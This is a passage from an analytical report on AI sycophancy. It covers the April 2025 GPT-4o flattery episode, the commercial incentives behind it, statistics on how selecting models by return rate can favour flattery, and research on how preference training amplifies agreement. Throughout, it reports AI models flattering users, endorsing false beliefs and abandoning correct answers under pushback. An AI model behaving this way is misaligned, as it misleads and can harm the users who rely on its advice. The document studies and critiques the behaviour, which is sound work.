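OpenAI also had its own research, two studies that it and the MIT Media Lab summarised in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (21 March 2025). OpenAI's team ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions and compared the results with survey answers from users (more than 4,000, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries). The MIT team ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. They varied whether participants used text,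 a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. The team measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

People who used ChatGPT the most each day had the worst outcomes on average. This does not establish that heavy use caused those outcomes, because the researchers assigned the voices and topics at random but let participants decide how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. The assigned features did not clearly cause harm either, and the more engaging voice produced no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. The trial did not vary how much the model flattered people.

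According to the summary, emotional use was concentrated in a small group of people, so its effects "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends". Five weeks later OpenAI approved HH partly on the basis of an A/B test, whose results are normally reported as an average over everyone in it. A version could harm a few heavy users while raising every average. OpenAI's researchers had publicly described this limitation, although it isn't known whether anyone involved in the launch had their study in mind.

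### The argument from incentives

Many critics blamed commercial pressure before they had inside information. The day before OpenAI's first post, Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, compared flattery to the tricks websites use to make people do things they would rather not, such as subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. He argued that praising people so that they spend longer talking to a model is the same kind of trick. He later added that he considers sycophancy "largely deliberate, in service of maximizing benchmarks and user retention".

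Goedecke has a plausible account of how flattery could keep people coming back. ChatGPT calls someone a genius, the person publishes their work, the world ignores it, and the person returns to the chatbot for comfort. No one has measured how often this happens, but if it is common, the harm produces return visits, and a rising return rate would be a bad sign.

Goedecke's evidence that the flattery was deliberate is weaker. He quotes a post by Mikhail Parakhin, an industry insider, about the early development of a chatbot's memory. The developers had planned to let users see the profiles the system kept on them. People turned out to be "ridiculously sensitive" to descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the developers hid the profiles, and Parakhin gives this as the reason for "the extreme sycophancy RLHF". The quoted post does not name the company. It describes a deliberate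 choice to make a model more flattering, but the motive was to avoid offending people. That motive is commercial in the sense that any business dislikes offending its customers, but it is very different from a plan to make them return more often. Goedecke also concedes that only OpenAI knows how much ordinary users liked the new personality.

Esben Kran, founder of the AI safety research firm Apart Research, told VentureBeat that companies under pressure to justify valuations of $300 billion will be tempted to tolerate flattery and other manipulative habits. He particularly fears that OpenAI learned from the episode how to be sycophantic without the public noticing. This fear is reasonable but very hard to test, because an absence of complaints could mean either successful concealment or a real improvement.

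Kran's own benchmark complicates his case. DarkBench tests models for six manipulative behaviours, with sycophancy and attempts to build an emotional bond as separate categories. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy among the models his team tested from five major companies. VentureBeat takes this to show how much a model can change between minor updates, which implies that the team tested an earlier version than HH. If OpenAI had been cultivating flattery for profit ever since GPT-4o came out, the earlier version would probably have done worse. But DarkBench defines sycophancy as uncritically reinforcing a user's beliefs, so it may have missed much plain praise.

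Ordinary users also argue from incentives. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users thought that ChatGPT ended its replies with "Would you like me to..." to keep them engaged. Their suspicion is understandable, but such impressions are poor evidence of what a company intended, or even of when a fault began. One user, for example, remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and only the versions after May as sycophantic.

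### Why return visits fit both readings

OpenAI answered the charge in the August 2025 statement, which played down time spent and defended return visits. It said that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked" and that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe for the long term. The same day, it introduced break reminders for long sessions. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same defense of return visits, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

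The part about time is believable, since long conversations use OpenAI's computing power without raising a subscriber's monthly fee. But the company has a strong incentive to keep people coming back, because those who stop cancel. OpenAI has therefore disowned time spent, which it had least use for as a measure, and kept return visits, on which its income depends.

The company isn't necessarily being cynical, because better answers and flattery can produce the same return rate. Suppose OpenAI tests two new versions of a model on 1,000 people each, and 500 people in each group would have come back the next day with the old model. The first version writes better spreadsheet formulas, and 20 more people return because of it. The second flatters users, which brings back 30 more people who enjoyed the praise but loses 10 who noticed that the advice was bad. Both versions have a return rate of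 52%, and a manager who sincerely wants to help users would be as pleased with that figure as one who cares only about growth.

A short test will also overstate the net benefit of flattery, because people enjoy praise immediately but bad advice can take weeks to cause harm. OpenAI has not published how long it tested HH.

The release of GPT-5 gives a rough idea of what happens when OpenAI reduces the flattery. Scores of users complained about its colder tone, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By October, Turley was saying that the new model wasn't connecting with people. These reactions suggest that some of GPT-4o's appeal lay in its manner. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and a popular Google image generator had briefly put Gemini above ChatGPT in the app store, so the complaints cannot show how much flattery had increased usage.

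OpenAI's reaction was mixed. It restored the old model and set the 5% goal for daily users. Altman then said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and it offered a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one. In the same month, according to Schechner and colleagues, the company said that changes to GPT-5 had cut responses that broke its mental-health guidelines by 65%. Making GPT-5 less agreeable suggests that OpenAI did not care only about usage, but usage still mattered enough for it to set that goal when its safer model was proving less popular.

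In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether, despite protests from people who loved it. The decision seems to have sacrificed some engagement, but not much. Fortune (2026) reports that, by the company's count, only 0.1% of users still used the model every day, perhaps 100,000 people.

OpenAI clearly wanted to grow. In *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, Jin says the company wanted to reach that number by the end of 2025 and also missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026.

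### What advertising has changed

ChatGPT carried no advertisements in April 2025, so advertising revenue cannot explain why OpenAI launched HH. The company began testing ads in February 2026, and the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned the same week. In her New York Times opinion piece, *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit* (2026), she wrote that she had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how models were built and priced. She worries that ads create strong incentives for the company to override its own rules, as she believes they did at Facebook, though she does not think ads are wrong in themselves.

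She also writes that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". Although she had worked there, she doesn't present either claim as first-hand knowledge. She introduces the first with "it has been reported", and "likely" marks the second as her inference. Her piece is therefore a well-informed opinion about incentives rather than a further source for what happened in 2025.

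The incentives have changed since then. Under subscriptions alone, a reply to a free user brought in no money directly. It could pay off only if that person later subscribed, or if a larger audience impressed investors. According to Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the advertising business, most ChatGPT ads are priced by clicks or results. Revenue from a free user is then roughly

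visits × ads shown per visit × share of ads clicked × price per click.

OpenAI's income now depends partly on how often users return. This weakens Lambert's argument that long use only costs OpenAI money, at least for users who see ads. But income also depends on clicks, which limits how much OpenAI can earn from flattery. Someone who comes back every evening to hear that a poem is brilliant probably clicks on very little, while someone choosing a mattress may click at once. With ads priced this way, OpenAI earns the most by being where people go when they want to buy something.

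Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business, though it is growing fast. Its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, a shopping peak that may have inflated it. OpenAI has projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. The $2 billion rate would be about 6% of that, although an annualised rate and a full year's revenue are not strictly comparable.

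Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but feared that later ones would not. So far the record is mixed. In January, OpenAI planned to start with ads at the bottom of answers and said they could not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). By August it was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). Accepting an ad for a health product isn't necessarily the same as showing ads beside a conversation about someone's illness. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), from October, shows a new format with product pictures that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image. These changes depart from the first version, but OpenAI had presented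 the original placement as a starting point.

The promise that ads will not influence answers seems to have held up better. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system that reads the conversation and picks the ads. In March OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust.

Keeping ads separate from answers protects users from advertisers who want ChatGPT to recommend their products, but it doesn't affect how OpenAI chooses which model to release. The January principles say "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", repeating a promise from August 2025, but they make no promise about getting users to return daily.

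## The case that metrics select for flattery without anyone intending it

According to the selection account, if flattery brings people back, the version of the model with the best return rate will tend to flatter, even if everyone at the company only wanted a better product.

Readers of Goedecke's essay objected that sycophancy couldn't be a dark pattern, because AI companies don't intend it. He answered that a dark pattern can be accidental. If the "unsubscribe" button on his own product broke, he argued, users wouldn't care whether he had broken it on purpose.

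To extend his example, suppose a company tries ten designs for its account page and keeps the one with the fewest cancellations, which wins because its unsubscribe button doesn't work. A programmer broke the button by accident, but the design was kept because the company wanted fewer cancellations, so accident and incentive are both true explanations. The same could be true of GPT-4o, if a badly weighted thumbs signal made one candidate flattering and a good return rate then helped get that candidate launched.

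An engineer can spend months trying to raise a model's score on a site like LM Arena without asking which qualities in the answers raise it, though Goedecke himself thinks the flattery is largely deliberate.

Lambert blames a "structural limitation" in how the industry works. Companies tune a single default model for very different people, and he says it is extremely hard to separate the benefits of a better personality from possible engagement traps. He also thinks staff may not notice the problem because many use carefully written prompts or special versions of the model and rarely see the personality that ordinary users get.

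Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call sycophancy "a predictable failure mode" of training on short-term preferences. The results that matter most in personal advice, such as whether someone later regrets a decision, appear after days or weeks, and companies rarely measure them. Companies instead optimise what they can count today, mostly approval and engagement. This diagnosis is close to Lambert's but less forgiving, because a company has a weaker excuse for a failure it could have predicted.

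### Ten candidates and one launch

Some simple statistics show how choosing a model for one trait can change another. Suppose a company has ten candidates whose return rates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. On average, the best of the ten will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of a normal population lies within one standard deviation of the mean.) Suppose also that return rate and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.4 across candidates. The winner's expected sycophancy, measured from the average candidate, is then

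correlation × winner's expected lead on return rate = 0.4 × 1.54 ≈ 0.62 standard deviations.

With these figures, the winner is more sycophantic than the average candidate in about three out of four launches, even though nobody has looked at sycophancy.

The table shows how the result changes with the correlation and the number of candidates. In most rows, the winner's lead is half the expected range that Cook (2026) gives in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*.

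| Candidates | Winner's lead on return rate | Extra sycophancy at correlation −0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.16 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.15 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 27 | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The correlation matters more than the number of candidates. Doubling the correlation doubles the effect, while going from 10 candidates to 100 raises it by only about 60%. Only a handful of candidates reportedly reached the A/B tests that HH won, so the row for five may be closest to that case. The row for 27 is also plausible. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LM Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper also says that developers very commonly end up with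 several final candidates, and that a clear lead on such a leaderboard can determine which one they choose.

The calculation assumes that sycophancy rises linearly with return rate, that the candidates are independent, and that the company measures return rate perfectly and chooses on it alone. No real launch meets all these conditions. Near-identical candidates give the company less real choice than the same number of independent ones, and companies also consider safety and ability.

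Measurement is also imperfect. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on LM Arena, one scored 1069 and the other 1052. Part of any winner's lead is luck, which has nothing to do with flattery. If chance accounts for half the variation in measured return rates, the correlation of 0.4 shrinks to 0.28 and the extra sycophancy falls from 0.62 standard deviations to 0.44.

Better testing can make the problem worse. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) describes a part of Amazon that began to discount noisy test results in 2024. Its teams then ran fewer but more precise tests, and the ratio of signal to noise more than doubled. If a chatbot company chose models by how often users return, the same good practice would make it better at picking out the flattering ones.

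The effect of a 0.62 standard deviation increase depends on how much the candidates differ. If the average candidate gives a sycophantic reply 10% of the time and the standard deviation is one percentage point, the winner's expected rate is 10.6%, an increase too small for anyone to notice. If the standard deviation is five points, the expected rate is about 13%. A single round of selection among similar candidates is therefore unlikely to turn a sensible model into one that recommends investing $30,000 in a business selling excrement on a stick.

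Repeated rounds of selection could have a larger effect. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each winner became the starting point for the next ten candidates, and nothing counteracted the drift, five rounds would add about 3.1 standard deviations. Other reward signals do counteract it. Selection therefore explains a slow drift better than the sudden change in late April, which probably needed a training error as well. Altman implied a slow drift when he blamed "the last couple of" updates.

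### Whether flattery brings people back

No company has published the correlation between sycophancy and return rate across its candidates, so the 0.4 is an assumption. If the true correlation is zero, choosing by return rate does not favour flattery.

The evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had dealt with the sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. But in the live chats, the researchers had instructed the comparison model to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, and many people would prefer almost any other model to one that did this. The result is therefore weak evidence about how users would choose between two ordinary candidate models, one slightly warmer than the other.

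Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made a comparison closer to that choice. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest or share money, and before many of these they chatted with either a normal chatbot or one prompted to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again for a later task, a choice that the researchers carried out for some of them. This last difference is small and only marginally significant, but it is the opposite of what the selection account predicts.

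The same researchers sent standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model offered more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no upward trend since 2024. If selection pushed steadily towards more flattery, one would expect the imbalance to have grown.

These results are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much. Return rate would then rise with sycophancy up to a point and fall beyond it, and selection would push models only as far as that point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have tuned their models to the level users prefer, though similar training methods across the industry could also explain why all the models lean the same way. The level users prefer could still be too high for their own good. Users may also prefer more flattery about a quarrel with a sister than about a decision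 on a share portfolio, and most of the tasks in this experiment were less personal.

Flattery might keep users even if they don't enjoy it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, built a mathematical model in which agreement earns the company nothing directly. A user doesn't know whether a chatbot is as reliable on her topic as its maker advertises, and she leaves once she is convinced it isn't. She checks some answers against other sources, and each check tends to hurt the less reliable chatbot because its answers are usually further from the truth.

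If a user checks every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, since bold answers look like the work of a well-informed model. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving at least some answers towards what she already believes, because she is less likely to check those. The economists assume that the company works out its policy in advance, but a company that merely kept whichever version held its users longest might arrive at much the same policy by trial and error. The theory covers agreement about facts but doesn't explain gushing praise.

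Approval and sycophancy rose together in Grok 4.1, a chatbot model that xAI released in November 2025. xAI's announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), reports that the model won 64.78% of blind comparisons on live traffic with the model it replaced. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 went along with the user at a rate of 0.07, and the two versions of Grok 4.1 did so at rates of 0.19 and 0.23. One release cannot establish a correlation, particularly when so much else about the model had changed, but it does show that users can prefer a new model overall even when it is markedly worse on a standard test of sycophancy.

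### A scale from slip to design

A mistake and an incentive can both contribute to the same launch, so it helps to ask what the people who approved it knew and wanted. Criminal law has long graded fault this way. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have used for their criminal laws, has four grades: negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose. Adding a blameless slip below negligence gives a scale for judging the release of a flattering model.

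| Step | What was true of the people who approved the launch |
|---|---|
| Unforeseeable slip | They did not see the risk, and a careful developer would not have seen it either |
| Negligence | They did not see a substantial risk that they should have seen |
| Recklessness | They saw the risk and went ahead without a good enough reason |
| Knowing tolerance | They knew, or were practically certain, that the model flattered users, and released it for other reasons |
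| Deliberate design | They wanted the model to flatter users |

Whether a flaw was a slip or negligence depends on how much the field already knew. In 2023, Anthropic researchers published the sycophancy test that xAI later used, so by April 2025 no large developer could call the general risk unforeseeable. A company could still argue that a particular form of sycophancy was new.

Negligence becomes recklessness if the people who made the decision were actually aware of the risk. A memo that never left the research team isn't enough to show that awareness. The reasons for going ahead matter too, because the Code requires the risk to be unjustifiable. For example, releasing a slightly flattering model to fix a serious security fault might be defensible.

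To show knowing tolerance rather than recklessness, an investigator needs evidence that the company knew the model flattered people, not just that it might. A poor score on a sycophancy test, read before the launch, comes much closer to showing this than a tester's remark that the tone seems off, which suggests only a risk.

Flattery is deliberate only if someone was counting on it. Managers who choose a model because more users return to it, and regret that it also flatters, are tolerating a side effect. If they ask engineers for more praise, or reject an equally good model because it praises people less, the flattery is deliberate. That can be true even when the motive is mild, like the wish to avoid giving offence in Parakhin's story.

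The Code also applies its grades to each element of an offence separately. This is useful here, because someone can know that a model flatters users without realising that it might encourage one of them to stop taking medication. An accusation should therefore specify what the company is supposed to have known. It should also specify who knew it, since testers, researchers and executives may each have had a different part of the picture. (Laws that apply to AI companies have their own tests of intent.)

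The public record supports a finding of at least negligence in the April 2025 launch. OpenAI admits that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had no launch test for it. Whether the launch was reckless depends on whether those who approved HH understood that the testers' doubts were about flattery. There is no public evidence that anyone chose HH because it flattered people.

### Excusing everyone, or convicting everyone

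One objection to the selection account is that it excuses everyone, because no particular person seems to have done anything wrong if flattery emerges from an A/B test.

But people choose the test and the rule for picking a winner, and can change both. Suppose the company in the earlier example scores its ten candidates for sycophancy, discards the worse half, and picks the one with the best return rate from the remaining five. With a correlation of 0.4 and accurate scores, the winner will on average be about half a standard deviation less sycophantic than the average candidate. Its expected lead on return rate drops from 1.54 standard deviations to about 0.8, partly because there are fewer candidates to choose from. Before the company has measured sycophancy, it can truthfully say it didn't know about this trade-off. If it knows about the trade-off and still selects on return rate alone,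 commercial pressure becomes the better explanation.

The company might not notice the link for quite a while. With only ten candidates, a true correlation of 0.4 would reach the usual standard of statistical significance about one time in five. With 50 candidates, pooled from five updates, it would do so about four times in five. This supports the claim that a first failure can be innocent. It also means the company should keep and score its rejected candidates, because nobody outside the company can.

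A written rule against flattery isn't enough to prevent it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and harmful behaviour emerged even when the models had been told to stay truthful. Disinformation isn't flattery, but a company risks a similar result if it prohibits a behaviour in its guidelines and then rewards whatever attracts an audience.

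The opposite objection is that, by this account, every company that measures use is at fault. Almost all AI companies measure it, and for good reasons. For example, a drop in the share of users who return may be the first sign that a model has become worse.

Companies go wrong when they choose models by a usage measure that rises with flattery and don't check for flattery separately. Measuring use is harmless in itself. A company deserves little blame if it screens for sycophancy first or has good evidence that the correlation between use and flattery is near zero. Even Anderson and colleagues would let companies keep ordinary preference training as the default. They want providers to offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term well-being, which companies could evaluate by asking consenting users how things turned out days or weeks later.

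### When the flaw comes back

A second failure deserves a harsher judgement than the first, because by then the company knows that its process can produce a flattering model and that its tests can miss the flattery. The people who approve the next launch can no longer easily say they hadn't thought of the risk.

Recurrence is also evidence about the cause. Suppose that a one-off training error has a 10% chance of coming back within a year of being corrected, while flattery favoured by the selection rule has a 50% chance if the company leaves the rule alone. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should favour selection by five to one after a recurrence. But recurrence does not help to distinguish unintended selection from commercial pressure, because the rule stays in place under both explanations. Distinguishing them requires looking at what the company did after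 the first failure.

Outsiders can hold OpenAI to its own promises. Besides its promise to block launches over bad behaviour, it promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to publish known limitations with each update. If a later model passed honest tests but flattered people in a new way, such as by calmly agreeing with a delusion without praising the user, that might again be negligence or even a slip. Skipping the tests to meet a launch date would be reckless. If managers saw a bad score and launched anyway because the usage figures were good, they would be knowingly tolerating the flaw.

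The warning reached other companies too. xAI released Grok 4.1 almost seven months after the GPT-4o affair, when its own figures showed that the model was roughly three times as likely as Grok 4 to go along with a user's wrong answer. xAI says in the model card that it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic, but it doesn't explain why the rate rose or why it considered the new rate acceptable. On the scale, this looks like knowing tolerance of that behaviour, whatever xAI believed about the harm.

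That verdict seems unfair in one respect. xAI ran the test and published the result, yet a company that had never tested its model would appear less at fault. If knowledge alone made fault worse, companies would have a reason not to test. The *Model Penal Code* partly closes this loophole by treating people as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe that it isn't. A company that has read OpenAI's postmortem, chooses its models by users' approval and still declines to run a cheap, published test may come close to meeting that standard. It also leaves the public without the kind of figure that xAI disclosed.

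## Whether ordinary preference training produces flattery on its own

Knowing how much flattery preference training produces on its own helps in judging whether a company wanted a flattering model. Almost every chatbot goes through this training, which pushes a model towards responses that people, or models imitating people, prefer. If it can produce a sycophantic model even when the developer has no interest in usage, then sycophancy in a commercial product is weak evidence of the company's motive.

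### The first evidence

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022) included tests in which users introduced themselves as holding a view, for example on politics, and then asked a multiple-choice question. Larger models more often picked the answer that suited the user. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pre-trained models already did this, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training, neither added to it nor removed it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's pre-trained models in 2023, the models showed little or no sycophancy.

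*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. They sometimes dropped correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

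The Anthropic researchers then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen between pairs of responses. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised a response's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, even with truthfulness held constant. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

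The crowdworkers compared responses, and their choices contain no information about whether anyone returned to a product. A company could therefore train on this data without looking at usage figures and still reward the model, to some extent, just for agreeing with users.

It is less clear how much sycophancy such training adds. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic response above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time. Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, two of the three forms they measured fell. Claude 2 was sycophantic before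 reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

### A developer with no subscriptions to sell

The Allen Institute for AI is a nonprofit with almost no stake in how much people use its models. It builds the OLMo and Tülu models for research and publishes versions from different stages of training, so outsiders can see at which stage a behaviour appears.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families, including OLMo-2 and Tülu 3. They asked a multiple-choice question, waited for a correct answer and then objected without giving a reason. Pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. Every later version that the researchers could compare with its pre-trained ancestor gave way more often. Preference training had opposite effects on OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, which the same institute trained with different recipes. In OLMo-2, it increased the tendency to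 give way, which had already grown during supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, it reduced this tendency, which was strongest after supervised fine-tuning.

Every pre-trained model, however, already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question. This difference may explain much of the dispute over where sycophancy comes from, since Perez and colleagues had tested for agreement with a view stated in the prompt, while others had tested whether models gave in under pressure.

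According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), OLMo 3 became significantly more sycophantic during preference training, although most of the preferences did not come from people. For most pairs, a large model wrote the response to be preferred and a much smaller one wrote the response to be rejected. An automated judge found almost no sycophancy in the pairs, and filtering out 30,000 of them reduced the behaviour only slightly. One explanation, from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), is that a model can pick up sycophancy from the models that wrote its training responses, even when the responses look neutral.

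*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that a large part of the rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy came earlier, late in pre-training, when the institute added examples of instructions and answers. On that paper's measures, the later stages raised or lowered the model's tendency to yield only moderately. The papers probably disagree partly because they measure different behaviours.

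Whichever training stage matters most, the institute's models became sycophantic even though it had no subscription income to protect. But the models are small, and the tests mostly measure whether they give in on questions of fact or opinion. These results do not show that a nonprofit would have produced a chatbot that praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius.

### When training amplifies a bias

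Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition under which preference training makes a model more sycophantic than it was before. Take a message in which the user reveals a false belief, and let y be a possible response. The result needs four quantities:

- π₀(y) is the probability that the model gives response y before preference training.
- r(y) is the reward model's score for that response.
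- β is the strength with which training pushes the model towards high scores.
- A(y) is 1 if the response endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't.

If training works perfectly, the new probability of each response is

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) ÷ Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the old model's responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The probability of endorsing the false belief then changes by

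Cov(A, e^(βr)) ÷ Z = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agreeing responses tend to have high scores. p is the old model's probability of agreeing, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing responses and among the others. Since everything else in the formula is positive, training amplifies sycophancy exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

Suppose, for illustration, that every agreeing response scores 1.0 and every correction 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β). A model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 41% of the time when β is 1, 54% when it is 2 and 76% when it is 4. A model that agreed only 1% of the time will reach just 2.7% when β is 2. The same flaw in the reward can therefore do much more harm in one model than in another.

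The score gap comes from the people who compare the responses. Reward models usually assume that the larger the difference between two scores, the likelier people are to choose the higher-scoring response. Let P be the probability that people choose a particular agreeing response over a particular correction. If that assumption holds and there is plenty of data, the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses is

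B = average of log(P ÷ (1 − P)) over all such pairs.

When training pressure is weak, sycophancy rises if B is positive. B can be negative even when people usually prefer agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the flattery is so bad. B is then about −0.09, and training slightly reduces sycophancy. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring responses dominate, so a few flattering responses with unusually high scores can reverse the result.

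To measure how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also had a model write several responses to a question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement scored higher and decreased on the rest.

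So the reward favoured the correction on most questions. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and the test responses were written specifically for the test. Still, the theory shows that flattery can increase without anyone choosing it, as long as the people comparing responses slightly prefer it.

It also proposes that developers subtract a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents a rise is log(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β. In the example above this is 0.5, which equals the unfair advantage that agreement had. The developer needs a reliable way to detect these responses, and Shapira and colleagues have not tried their version of the penalty in full training.

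They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message judges the responses, because that person may share the mistake. If so, a company's users are a riskier source of preferences than independent annotators.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

The Meta study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, dated October 2026, measured this preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices. Unlike earlier work, it assessed whether agreement was warranted. An automated grader first judges whether each of the user's claims is valid, then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not, so the study's absolute rates are probably somewhat high.

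The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers taking the user's role | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
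| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, since people should prefer responses that accept true claims. The gap on valid factual claims was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred responses were also less likely to challenge the user without good reason.

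This is more consistent with the earlier analysis of HH-RLHF than it first appears. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, but even the best predictors were weak.

The figures on invalid moral and interpersonal claims are more worrying. These include one-sided accounts of a quarrel, where the April 2025 model's kind of flattery could do real damage. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured the response that took the user's side, while the annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured the one that didn't. The visitors were judging answers to their own questions, which fits the conjecture about people who share their own mistakes. But the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and participants, so the comparison can't show whether that explains the difference.

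Community Alignment has the problem too. Among its American annotators, the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, although this figure is based on only 375 comparisons.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their conclusion fairly describes the choices, but they did not train any model on them. As the formula shows, a small bias can grow under strong training. A model trained on many valid claims may also learn to agree in general, even if people rewarded agreement for good reasons.

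### Instructions to be supportive

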